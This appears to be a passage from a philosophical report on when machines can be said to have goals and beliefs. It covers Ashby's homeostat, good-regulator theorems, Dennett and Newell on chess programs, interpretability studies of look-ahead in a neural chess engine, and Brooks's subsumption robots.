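The objection that the definition admits too much is harder to answer. Later philosophers looked for two signs of a goal: a system reaches the same state from different starting points, and it returns there after a disturbance. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl does both. So does a room with no heater, whose equation, *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.1(outdoor − *x*(*t*)), has the same form as a thermostat's with the outdoor temperature as its set point. The 1943 requirement that the object supply its own energy does exclude the marble.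 But Rosenblueth and colleagues also classified a bird's soaring flight as passive, and it would be odd to say that a hawk has no purpose while it soars.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel and others tried to exclude the marble by adding conditions. One proposal was that two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, but a pendulum with a steel weight above a magnet has two such forces and still no goal. Nagel later required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from how the system is put together. For example, a Watt governor slows a steam engine that runs too fast, but only while the two are connected. Bedau replies that the marble also stops returning if the bowl is smashed. He concludes that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning value.

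### The homeostat

Unlike a thermostat, which has a part that holds the set point, the *homeostat* had no part that corresponded to the goal of the whole machine. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built it in 1948 from four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The position of each magnet determined the current that its unit sent to the others, and the currents that the unit received moved its magnet.

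If a magnet swung beyond fixed limits, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings. Each setting determined how strongly and in which direction the currents acted on the magnet. Ashby had chosen the values from a table of random numbers. The four switches, which together had 390,625 combinations, kept moving until all four magnets stayed within their limits. If Ashby then reversed a connection and made the machine unstable, the switches started moving again.

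A simplified machine with two units shows why stability depends on the whole machine. Suppose unit A's next position is *a* times B's present position, and B's next position is *b* times A's. After two steps, each position is *ab* times what it was. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.3, the product is 0.6 and any disturbance dies out. If *b* is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.6 and the disturbance grows until a unit passes its limit and changes its setting. Unit A is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from unit A alone whether the machine is stable.

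Each unit has limits for its own magnet, which one might call represented goals. But no unit measures the stability of all four or compares it with anything. The stability of the whole was Ashby's purpose, and an observer can reasonably attribute this goal to the machine. The machine reaches it because the search continues while any magnet is out of bounds and stops once none is. Explaining why that works requires both the rule that every unit follows and the fact that enough of the combinations are stable.

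### Testing for a controlled variable

William T. Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, complained in 1978 that all arguments about inner purposes, his own included, had been qualitative and had settled nothing. His own approach was to test whether a system controls a particular variable:

1. Choose a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move it if nothing controlled it.
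3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable really moves.
4. If it moves much less than expected, look for the action that opposes the disturbance, and check that the control fails when the system can no longer sense the variable.

A suitable disturbance for the room is a drop in outdoor temperature from 10 degrees to 0. The table gives the temperature at which the room settles.

| Outdoor temperature | No heater | Thermostat | Thermostat with integral term |
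|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Change in the room | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The thermostat reduces the effect of the disturbance to a fifth, so it controls the room's temperature, though imperfectly. With the integral term, it removes the effect completely once the room has settled. The heater's output fails the test, because without the integral term it doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 degrees per step, whereas the cold would not have changed it if there were no thermostat. This rules out the theory that the device is trying to save fuel.

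An observer can also find the set point from the same measurements. The heater supplies 1.6 degrees per step when the room is at 16, and 0.8 when it is at 18. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 20, the temperature at which the device would do nothing. This works without opening the device, even if no part of it stores the number.

The test also gives a sensible answer for the marble if the prediction in step 2 includes the bowl. The marble then moves exactly as far as expected, and there is no sensor to block. Someone who treated the bowl as the controller would predict that the marble rolls away, and would conclude that the bowl controls its position. The test therefore depends on first deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, although step 4 makes some choices look better than others.

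### What regulation proves about the parts

Passing this test shows that something opposes the disturbance. Several mathematical results seem to show that a successful regulator must also contain a model of what it regulates. The best known comes from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

Their theorem concerns a regulator that knows the full state of the system and responds to it. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability, as low as possible. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the result, the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system. Roughly, this means the system's state determines what the regulator does, so the regulator behaves like a coarse copy of the system.

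The title claims much more than this. Suppose a room has two equally good radiators, and on cold days the regulator picks one at random. The room's temperature is just as predictable as it would be if the choice were fixed, so this regulator may be optimal, but the state of the room does not determine its action. The theorem excludes it only by requiring the simplest regulator. A regulator that always did the same thing would count as a model if that action were always best. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a room that is always at 5 degrees has a perfectly predictable temperature. The theorem also assumes that the regulator already knows the system's state, so it doesn't show that a regulator must work anything out.

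The *internal model principle*, which the engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s, is more specific about the parts but applies to fewer systems. The system must be linear, meaning that effects add up and scale in proportion, and a known linear rule must generate the disturbance. To keep the system stable and bring the error to zero, even after small changes in the system, a controller that works from the error must contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbance.

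The integral term is such a copy. A constant outdoor temperature follows the rule "the next value equals the present one", and so does the running total *z* once the error is zero. The simpler thermostat has no part that follows this rule, so an error remains. A single integral term is not enough when the outdoor temperature changes steadily. If the outdoor temperature falls by one degree per step, the total must grow by one per step to compensate, so the error must stay at one degree and the room at 19.

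The assumption about small changes is essential. With an outdoor thermometer, the simpler thermostat could add 0.1(20 − outdoor) to its heat and hold the room at exactly 20 without an integral term. But if the heat loss through the walls rose from 0.1 to 0.12 of the temperature difference per step, the room would settle at about 19.2 on a freezing day.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that choose well after their environment changes. Their theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, that its actions do not affect the facts it has to predict, and that no single action is best in every environment. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes, one can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices.

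Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that heating a hall in advance costs £1 and saves £4 if the night turns cold, so heating is worthwhile when the chance of cold is above a quarter. An experimenter tells the agent that the night will be ordinary with probability *q* and will otherwise certainly be warm. If the agent stops heating when *q* falls below a half, it acts as if half of ordinary nights are cold, because a half times a half gives the threshold of a quarter.

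The thermostat does not meet the theorem's conditions. It still works when the weather changes, but if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the device would cool a cold room, and the gap between the room's temperature and the resting temperature would grow by 30% per step. An agent that chose correctly after being told of the swap would need information about how heaters and coolers affect rooms. The theorem shows that the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its action for each situation, contains this information. It doesn't show that any component stores the information separately, and a huge table of situations and actions could also satisfy the theorem.

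In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop most of these assumptions and prove a different kind of result. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of device and environment that count as success, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The device is a good regulator if some collection of states lies within the good set and the system, once in that collection, never leaves it. The observer can interpret each state of the device as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the collection. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a reasoner's would after each new sensor reading, although the reasoner may forget some of what it has learned.

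The thermostat with the integral term fits this well. Once it has settled, its running total equals 20 minus the outdoor temperature. A total of 20 can therefore stand for the belief that the room is at 20 degrees and that it is 0 degrees outside, and a total of 10 for the belief that it is 10 degrees outside. The device has no outdoor thermometer, but its settled total still indicates the outdoor temperature.

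But the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. They expect richer models in systems whose internal states depend closely on what happens around them, such as a detective following up clues. They do not claim that a regulator must contain a separate model among its parts. They hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the observer chooses the goal and what counts as the device.

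### The thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued on practical grounds for attributing beliefs to thermostats. He thought such attributions are most straightforward when we know a machine's structure, but most useful when we know very little about it. An observer often can't see a program's current state, and simulating the program and its surroundings may be far too slow, so a statement about what the program believes can be the best available summary.

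The philosopher John Searle asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold in here, and it's just right. Searle told this story, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), as his favourite example of exaggerated claims about computers. McCarthy agreed that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He later compared the case to the numbers zero and one, which people hardly need for counting but which make the number system work better.

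The comparison is fair up to a point. "It believes the room is too cold" corresponds to a reading below the set point, and anyone can check this by holding a match under the sensor of a thermostat in a cold room. The heater will switch off, as it should if the device now "believes" that the room is too hot. That belief is false, though as with the robot at the wrong door, nobody could tell that from the device alone. But this supports only a very thin notion of belief, because the thermostat cannot combine "it's too cold in here" with anything else, for example to conclude that somebody has left a window open.

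## A chess program: aims that no line of code states

A thermostat compares only two numbers, whereas a chess program compares thousands or millions of positions before it moves. People who play against a chess program soon start to describe what it wants and fears, and these descriptions help them win. The programmers can read every line of the code, but some of the aims that players attribute to the program are not stated in any line.

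### Generator, evaluation and search

A classical chess program has three main parts. The *move generator* lists the legal moves in a position. The *evaluation function* gives a position a score, usually measured in pawns, that is positive if White is better off. The *search* plays moves and replies on an internal board, calls the evaluation function at the end of each line, and works back from the scores to choose a move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a very fast machine of this type.

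Here is a crude evaluation function, made up for illustration:

score = material + 0.1 × queen room + 0.3 × development

Each term is White's total minus Black's. Material is the value of the pieces on the board, queen room is the number of squares the queen can move to, and development is the number of knights and bishops that have left their starting squares.

Suppose each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares. The program plays White and looks two moves ahead, one by each side. The full tree has several hundred sequences of moves, but three moves and two replies are enough to show the method.

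| White's move | Score if Black plays knight to c6 | Score if Black plays knight to f6 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Bishop to c4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Knight to f3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

From h5 the white queen can reach 13 squares. After Black's knight goes to c6, the black queen can reach 4, so queen room adds 0.9 to White's score. Black has one developed piece and White has none, which subtracts 0.3 and leaves 0.6. Material is level in all six positions.

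The search assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Each of White's moves is therefore worth the lower score in its row, and the program plays the move *m* with the highest of these values:

value of *m* = minimum, over Black's replies *r*, of score(*m*, *r*)

This procedure is called *minimax*, and here it selects queen to h5. It doesn't need all six scores. Once the queen move guarantees 0.6, the search can reject the bishop move after one reply that holds it to 0.0, without scoring the other reply. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time.

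### The early queen

Queen to h5 is a beginner's move. Black brings out a knight, White brings out a bishop, and Black attacks the queen with a pawn. The queen retreats to f3 and Black brings out the other knight. White has used two of its four moves on the queen, and Black is ahead in development. The evaluation function still gives White a score of 1.0, because White's queen can reach 14 squares and Black's only one. Searching further along this line would therefore not have led the program to reject queen to h5.

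Dennett described a program with the same weakness in "A Cure for the Common Code?", a chapter of his book *Brainstorms* (1978). A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett used the case to argue against the view that every belief requires a stored sentence with the same content.

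In the made-up program, the tendency comes from the weight on queen room. A programmer might have chosen that weight for the middle of the game, when an active queen is often an advantage. The formula has no term for the opening, but the queen can gain many squares in one move then, while little else changes the score. If the programmer lowers the weight from 0.1 to 0.03, the score for queen to h5 falls to −0.03 and the program plays bishop to c4 instead.

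Other programs could acquire the habit differently. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, works through several possibilities:

- A rule may tell the program, in certain circumstances, to set itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, the program will construct the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs, although the code never mentions it.
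- The program may consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few early moves will pass, and the program will reach the queen too soon.
- The program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights.
- The program may contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen".

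Cummins sets aside the first case, in which the goal is represented, as uninteresting. He suggests that the goal in the third is really the opponent's. He denies that the fourth is a belief, though it looks like the clearest case of one. The program carries out the instruction without representing it, as a rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it. He thinks a system knows or believes something only if the system represents it, can use it as a premise in reasoning, and can revise it in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes much closer to meeting these conditions than its rule about the queen.

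An opponent needs to know only that the queen will probably come out, so that she can plan to develop her pieces while attacking it. All these mechanisms produce the same habit in ordinary games, so one sentence covers them all. But an engineer who wants to remove the habit must know which mechanism causes it. Reversing the order in which the program considers its pieces would help in the second case and do nothing in the fourth. In the third, the habit would disappear by itself against opponents too weak to exploit the bad tactics.

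### Dennett's argument and Newell's level

Dennett begins his case for the intentional stance by pointing out that someone playing against a chess computer does best to treat it as a rational player. If only one move saves the computer's queen, the opponent will expect that move from almost any competent program, whatever its code.

He then argues that the success of such predictions reveals something about the world. Martians who could predict every move of a chess tournament from physics, but never thought of the players as wanting to win, would miss that very different physical events, such as a hand lifting a piece or a program printing a line of text, can be the same move made for the same reason. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises his position, belief is an objective phenomenon, but one can see it only by adopting a strategy of prediction and confirm it only by that strategy's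 success.

The remark about the queen does not fit this argument perfectly. The stance starts from the beliefs a system ought to have, and no chess player ought to believe in moving the queen early. Dennett allows for this by starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards. But the revision requires evidence, which the rival designer presumably got by watching the program play. By assuming that the program is otherwise rational, the designer can then predict, for example, that it will move the queen to safety when a pawn attacks it.

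Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar idea from computer engineering. Engineers already described computers at several levels, such as circuits, registers and programs. In "The Knowledge Level" (1982), Newell called the program level the symbol level and added the *knowledge level* above it. At the knowledge level, a system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. It follows a single law, the *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer must ascribe to the agent to derive its behaviour from this principle. It need not correspond to any particular data structure.

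Dennett and Newell both predict behaviour from goals, information and rationality, but they differ over what they are describing. Dennett offers a strategy that an observer may adopt towards anything, if it works. Newell held that levels are properties of the machines themselves, not just of how observers describe them. He also expected a symbol level beneath the knowledge level, with data structures and procedures that produce the behaviour the knowledge level rationalises. Dennett's stance does not commit an observer to such a level, and he meant the queen example to discourage that commitment.

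Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete. The principle does not determine which action an agent will take when several lead to a goal, or what happens when goals conflict. If a chess program can give checkmate immediately with either its rook or its bishop, one can predict at the knowledge level that it will give checkmate, but not which piece it will use. That may depend on which move the generator lists first, which is a fact about the symbol level.

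Chess also shows the limits of the knowledge level in another way. The rules determine the best result each side can force from any position, so an ideal reasoner that knew the rules and wanted to win would play perfectly. No computer has time to work out all the consequences of the rules, so predicting where a real program will go wrong requires knowing how far it searches and what it scores. The program's three scoring terms and two-move search are enough to derive queen to h5, a move that the knowledge level gives no reason to expect.

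### A machine with nothing but a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation lasting, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it would show only its programmers' intelligence.

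Programmers have calculated tables that give the correct result for every chess position with at most seven pieces. A program with such a table only looks up the positions it can reach in one move and chooses the best entry. Its opponent can still predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win and knows how, even though the program doesn't calculate her replies during the game.

A common answer to Block is that his machine could not exist. The number of possible conversations grows so fast with their length that no table could hold them all, so any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must work out its replies by some more compact method. This is a good reason to expect structure inside a capable machine, but it does not show what that structure is. It also does not apply to small tasks, for which people can and do build tables.

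We also cannot dismiss a table simply because its makers did the work in advance. MIT Technology Review's *higher games* points out that Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis for it, but that Kasparov had also inherited an enormous amount of exploration from other players, coaches and books. A table differs from a program with adjustable weights in how it uses such earlier work. Changing one entry in a table affects play only where that entry matters, while changing the weight on queen room may alter the program's choices in thousands of positions that nobody has listed.

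The table's moves still form a real pattern that can be described in terms of beliefs and desires. Block's machine shows only that such a pattern does not guarantee a matching structure inside the system that produces it.

### More than a convenience?

Critics often call Dennett an instrumentalist, someone who thinks talk of beliefs is useful without being true. Balderas Rosas (2014) notes in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that Dennett repeatedly rejected the label and called his position a mild realism.

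His fullest defence was the 1991 article "Real Patterns". He argued there that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description needs some corrections. For example, a list of whether a program moved its queen in the first six moves of 1,000 games takes 1,000 binary digits. If it did so in all but 40, one can instead write "it gets its queen out early, except in these games" and identify each exception with a ten-digit binary number. That takes 400 digits plus the sentence. Anyone with the record can shorten it this way, whatever they think about minds.

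Dennett also claimed that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, because experimenters can test the difference it makes by changing variables. The queen example only partly supports him. Lowering the weight on queen room changes the program's habits, but an experimenter has to look inside the program to learn which variable to change. From outside, she can vary only the positions and the opponent's moves, and this may not distinguish the mechanisms on Cummins's list. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a system might do equally well with nothing to decide between them. That may be true of some people, but with a chess program we can consult the code. Cummins complains that Dennett's theory lets people attribute beliefs without asking how these relate to what the system explicitly represents.

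The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who argue that AI is dangerous often predict that a system will pursue a goal in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Shah asked why these predictions should hold if calling the system an agent means only that the intentional stance has predicted its behaviour so far. The author replied that one can require the stance to work in new circumstances too, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about the system's internal structure or how it learned, and Shah accepted this.

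Suppose that "it gets its queen out early" and "it gives its queen as much room as possible" both fit a thousand games played by a chess program. The program then starts from an unfamiliar position in which a quiet pawn move opens more squares to the queen than any queen move would. Someone relying on the first description expects the queen to come out, while someone who has read the evaluation function expects the pawn move. More games of the usual kind would not have distinguished the two descriptions, so past success justifies a prediction only as far as there is reason to think that whatever produced it will keep working in the same way.

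### Sub-agents that get simpler

If a program chooses moves by consulting a part that judges positions, one might ask how that part judges. Philosophers use the term *homunculus*, or little man, for an inner agent that does the thing they wanted to explain. If each homunculus needs another inside it, the explanation never ends.

Dennett's solution is to allow homunculi as long as each does less than the system it helps to explain. The chess program chooses a move using one part that judges positions, another that lists moves, and a third that compares scores. Within the part that judges positions, a simpler part counts the squares open to a queen by stepping along a line until it meets a piece or the edge of the board. A processor's adders and logic gates can carry out every step, and we would no longer describe anything at this level as judging. The method resembles Cummins's functional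 analysis, except that its early stages use words such as "judge" to specify what a part must do before anyone knows how it does it.

Psychologists use the same method on people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, in which one component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual information, and a "central executive" coordinates the two and selects what is relevant. The executive still sounds rather like a little man, so the explanation is incomplete until someone decomposes that component too.

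The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to this practice in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They accused neuroscientists, and Dennett with them, of the *mereological fallacy*, the mistake of attributing to an animal's parts what makes sense only of the whole animal. They argued that it is the person, not the brain, who believes and decides. We find out what someone believes from what they say and do, and a brain cannot say or do such things. Bennett and Hacker allowed metaphors, analogies and new technical senses, as long as writers do not draw conclusions from them that hold only for the ordinary sense.

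Dennett replied that brain research had found, surprisingly, that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He thought the likeness close enough to justify using these words for them in a weakened sense. Balderas Rosas largely agrees with him. She thinks such words ascribe a function to a part, and researchers can discard them once they understand how the part performs it. Bennett and Hacker still thought that using the words this way hindered research, a question she leaves to neuroscientists.

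The defence seems sufficient for a chess program. "The evaluation function prefers open positions for the queen" is shorthand for saying that the function returns higher numbers for those positions. But the objection is still useful as a warning about where to look for faults. Whether the queen comes out early depends on the weights, the search depth and sometimes the opponent, so an engineer who says that the evaluation function "wants the queen out" may look in the wrong place. The designer in Dennett's story avoided this mistake by speaking of the whole program. Bennett and Hacker might still object that a program is not enough like a living creature to think anything, but that objection is not about parts and wholes.

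### Look-ahead in a neural chess engine

The strongest programs no longer rely on hand-written evaluation functions. *Chessformer* (2026) distinguishes programs that use alpha-beta search, programs that combine a neural network with a different kind of tree search, and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) uses a transformer to propose moves and normally to guide a tree search. The network also plays very well without that search. In a single pass through its layers, it gives every legal move in a position a probability. No programmer wrote a search into those layers, so researchers have asked whether training produced something similar.

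In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn must take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers counted each side's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity should contain information about h4 before White has played the first move.

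The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, so the researchers could test this by copying one square's numbers at one layer from a run on a slightly altered position into a run on the original (an interchange intervention). Replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves) by 1.88 on average at layer 10. A drop of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect from any other square averaged only 0.55.

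Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. One component of the network often carries information from the third move's destination to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set the single number that controls this connection to zero, and the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a small program to read the third move's destination from the network's activity. The program was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

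Jenner and colleagues had looked at only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their work to the fifth and seventh moves, where the evidence is weaker, and to positions with two good continuations. Interfering with the third move of one continuation often raised the probability of the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network weighs the two against each other. But Cruz could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

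These experiments support the higher-level description in a way that winning games cannot. "It plays the knight to g6 because the rook can then give checkmate" would also fit a network that had only learned which sacrifices tend to work. The swaps show that, in many hard puzzles, information about the later move helps to produce the earlier one. They do not show that the network uses an algorithm like minimax, and the second move, Black's reply, had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, so the results provide little evidence about quiet positions.

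Even when the network looks ahead, its move may not follow from what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The network showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too, though somewhat weaker ones. In 68% of the puzzles, it replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captured nor gave check.

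Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety. They estimated which changes to the network's activity would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, as defined in the hand-written evaluation function of an older program, Stockfish 8. Applying such a change near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more and lost 129 it had previously solved, while changes in random directions had much less effect. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, though it does not identify the mechanism. The training target did not cause the errors, since the search that generates it put 93% of its weight on the correct move on average when run on these puzzles.

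*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example in a newer Leela network. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave 35.8% to another move, a pawn capture. The paper traces the error to features that overrated a defensive role of White's own pawn on g2. Under Newell's principle, an agent that wants to win and knows that a move wins should play it, so the principle gives the wrong answer in this one position. To predict the pawn capture, an opponent would need either the details of the network or a remark in the style of Dennett's designer, such as "it thinks it should play safe".

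## Brooks's robots: behaviour without a central controller

In most mobile robots of the early 1980s, one part built a model of the surroundings from sensor data, a second used the model to plan a sequence of actions, and a third carried out the plan. Gat calls this design *sense-plan-act* in *On Three-Layer Architectures* and describes its weaknesses. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. If a step had an unexpected result, the robot still went on to the next one, and a researcher had to chase it to press the emergency stop button.

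In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, introduced the *subsumption architecture*, a robot design without a planner. No part of such a robot has a model of the whole situation or controls all the other parts. Brooks's robots still looked purposeful to observers, so they are a good test of whether purposeful behaviour requires a central controller.

### Layers and wires

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes robots whose smallest part is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Each machine has a few registers that hold numbers, and a new message overwrites the old number. The machines share no memory, so inside the robot one machine can affect another only by sending a message along a wire.

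A group of machines that links sensors to motors forms a *layer*, and each layer adds a behaviour to the robot. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers:

- The avoidance layer kept Allen away from obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. A wall one metre to the left would push with a force of 1 and a wall two metres to the right with a force of ¼, so Allen would move right. A separate reflex halted the robot if something was directly in front of it.
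- The wandering layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds and added it to the push from the obstacles. If the heading was straight ahead with a strength of 1, and the obstacles pushed to the right with a strength of 0.75, Allen would drive about 37 degrees to the right of straight ahead.
- The exploring layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, and its heading replaced the random one.

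The replacement happens on the wires. A wire from a higher layer can join a lower layer's wire in two ways. In *inhibition*, a message on the higher layer's wire blocks all messages on the lower layer's wire for a short time. In *suppression*, the message also replaces the ones it blocks, and the receiving machine processes it in the same way. In most of Brooks's robots, a clock tick lasted 0.04 seconds and a block lasted two ticks, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the higher layer failed, the lower layer's messages would get through again in about a tenth of a second. If Allen lost its exploring layer, it would still wander. If it also lost its wandering layer, it would still move away from anyone who approached. The delivery robot, by contrast, would have no route to follow if its planner had never worked.

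A higher layer in Allen had only limited control over the robot. The exploring layer sent out a heading, but the robot often left it to avoid obstacles, and the lower layers sent no message when this happened. The exploring layer had to use the turning of the wheels to work out where the robot had actually gone, and then correct the heading.

### Herbert fetches a can

Herbert, a more ambitious robot, collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT. Jonathan Connell programmed it for his 1989 doctoral thesis, which describes more than 40 separate behaviours running on 24 processors. According to Brooks, the processors were slow 8-bit chips, and each could send at most ten 24-bit messages per second over copper wires. He also reports that thirty infrared sensors detected nearby obstacles, and that fifteen behaviours moved the arm. A laser system measured distances up to about 12 feet in a 60-degree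 field in front of the robot and produced an image of 256 by 32 points every second.

No component stored the task of fetching a can or a list of its steps. A fetch was supposed to go as follows.

| What the sensors detect | What acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and obstacles nearby | Avoidance and wall-following behaviours | Herbert moves around the offices |
| A can-like shape in the laser image | The can finder, which drives the wheels | The arm is in line with the can and the wheels stop |
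| Wheels that are not turning | Arm behaviours | The arm starts to search |
| A can near the hand | Arm behaviours that use the hand's sensors | The can is between the two fingers |
| A break in the infrared beam between the fingers | The grasp reflex | The hand closes |
| An object in the hand | Arm behaviours | The arm pulls back |

According to Connell's thesis, Herbert then found its way home with a compass and its proximity sensors.

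The can finder stopped the wheels, and the arm behaviours, which monitored the wheels' rotation, began once they were still. The hand closed when something broke its beam. Neither the arm nor the hand needed a message from another module. Brooks reports that the modules that produced behaviour did not communicate inside the robot. Each took signals from sensors and sent its output to an arbitration network, which settled conflicts and drove the motors. One module affected another by changing the world in a way that the other's sensors could detect.

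This made Herbert flexible in ways nobody had to plan for. A person could put a can into its hand, and the hand would close and the arm would pull back, just as if the robot had found the can itself. A program working through a fixed list of steps would still have been on the step "find a can". But the design also seems prone to false alarms. If the arm starts whenever the wheels stop, it will also start when they stop for a reason other than finding a can, and a hand that closes whenever a beam is broken will grasp a coffee cup as readily as a can.

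Gat writes that Herbert was very unreliable and that there is no record of it completing a retrieval flawlessly. The table therefore shows the intended sequence, not a typical run.

### Is control only in the eye of the observer?

In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks claimed that each of his robots was a collection of competing behaviours, and that only an observer imputes central control to it. "Elephants Don't Play Chess" gives the example of a robot that followed moving objects by switching between two visual routines. One tracked a blob in the image but often lost it, and the other detected motion but gave many false signals, especially when the robot itself was moving. Together they let the robot follow a black rubbish bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Nothing in the program represented an object that persists from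 one moment to the next, although the robot seemed to be following one.

Brooks claims that no component coordinates the others. His claim is about the wiring, and it appears to be true of Herbert. But two other kinds of control remain, and neither is an observer's invention.

Herbert still regulates the angle between its arm and a can while the can finder turns the robot towards the can. The laser, the finder, the wheels and the can itself form a feedback loop that reduces this angle. If someone slid the can to the left at this stage, the robot should turn to follow it. Powers's test would then identify the angle as a controlled variable, even though part of the loop is outside the robot.

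Like the delivery robot, Brooks's robots coordinate their activities without a central controller. When two modules send different commands to the same motor, the arbitration network lets only one through. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, notes that such a robot needs no active arbitrator because its designers have built the preferences among its activities into the switching network. Someone who says "it puts avoiding collisions ahead of exploring" may therefore be describing an order of priority that is physically built into the robot's wiring.

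Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that the rejection of central control is what distinguishes Brooks's approach, and that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as those of traditional AI. Brooks later complained that critics had misread his 1991 paper. A historical article with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as clarifying that a robot may contain partial models of the world, but he rejects explicit representations of goals.

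Another of his group's robots, Toto, makes even that position hard to maintain. Toto built a map as it followed walls and corridors. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, an unused behaviour became the "place" for that landmark and formed links with the places next to it. A person chose a destination by pressing a button. Activation then spread from the destination through the links and guided the robot from one landmark to the next, although no part ever held the complete route. (Brooks wrote that a place becomes more active if it "believes" the robot is there, the kind of phrase to which Bennett and Hacker objected.)

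Toto's selected destination looks like a represented goal, since other parts of the robot respond to it and pressing a different button would send the robot elsewhere. Brooks could reply that the destination is a pattern of activity and not a stored symbol, but that changes only the form of the representation. Toto therefore seems to show that a robot can represent a goal without a central controller.

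### Kirsh's objection: tea for guests

Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, accepted that people and animals can do a surprising amount without reasoning. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. A piece either fits a gap or does not, and placing the right piece never makes a later piece impossible to place, so the player needs to see the pieces clearly but doesn't need to plan ahead. Kirsh calls behaviour of this kind *situation-determined*, because what the agent can perceive at each moment is enough to determine what to do.

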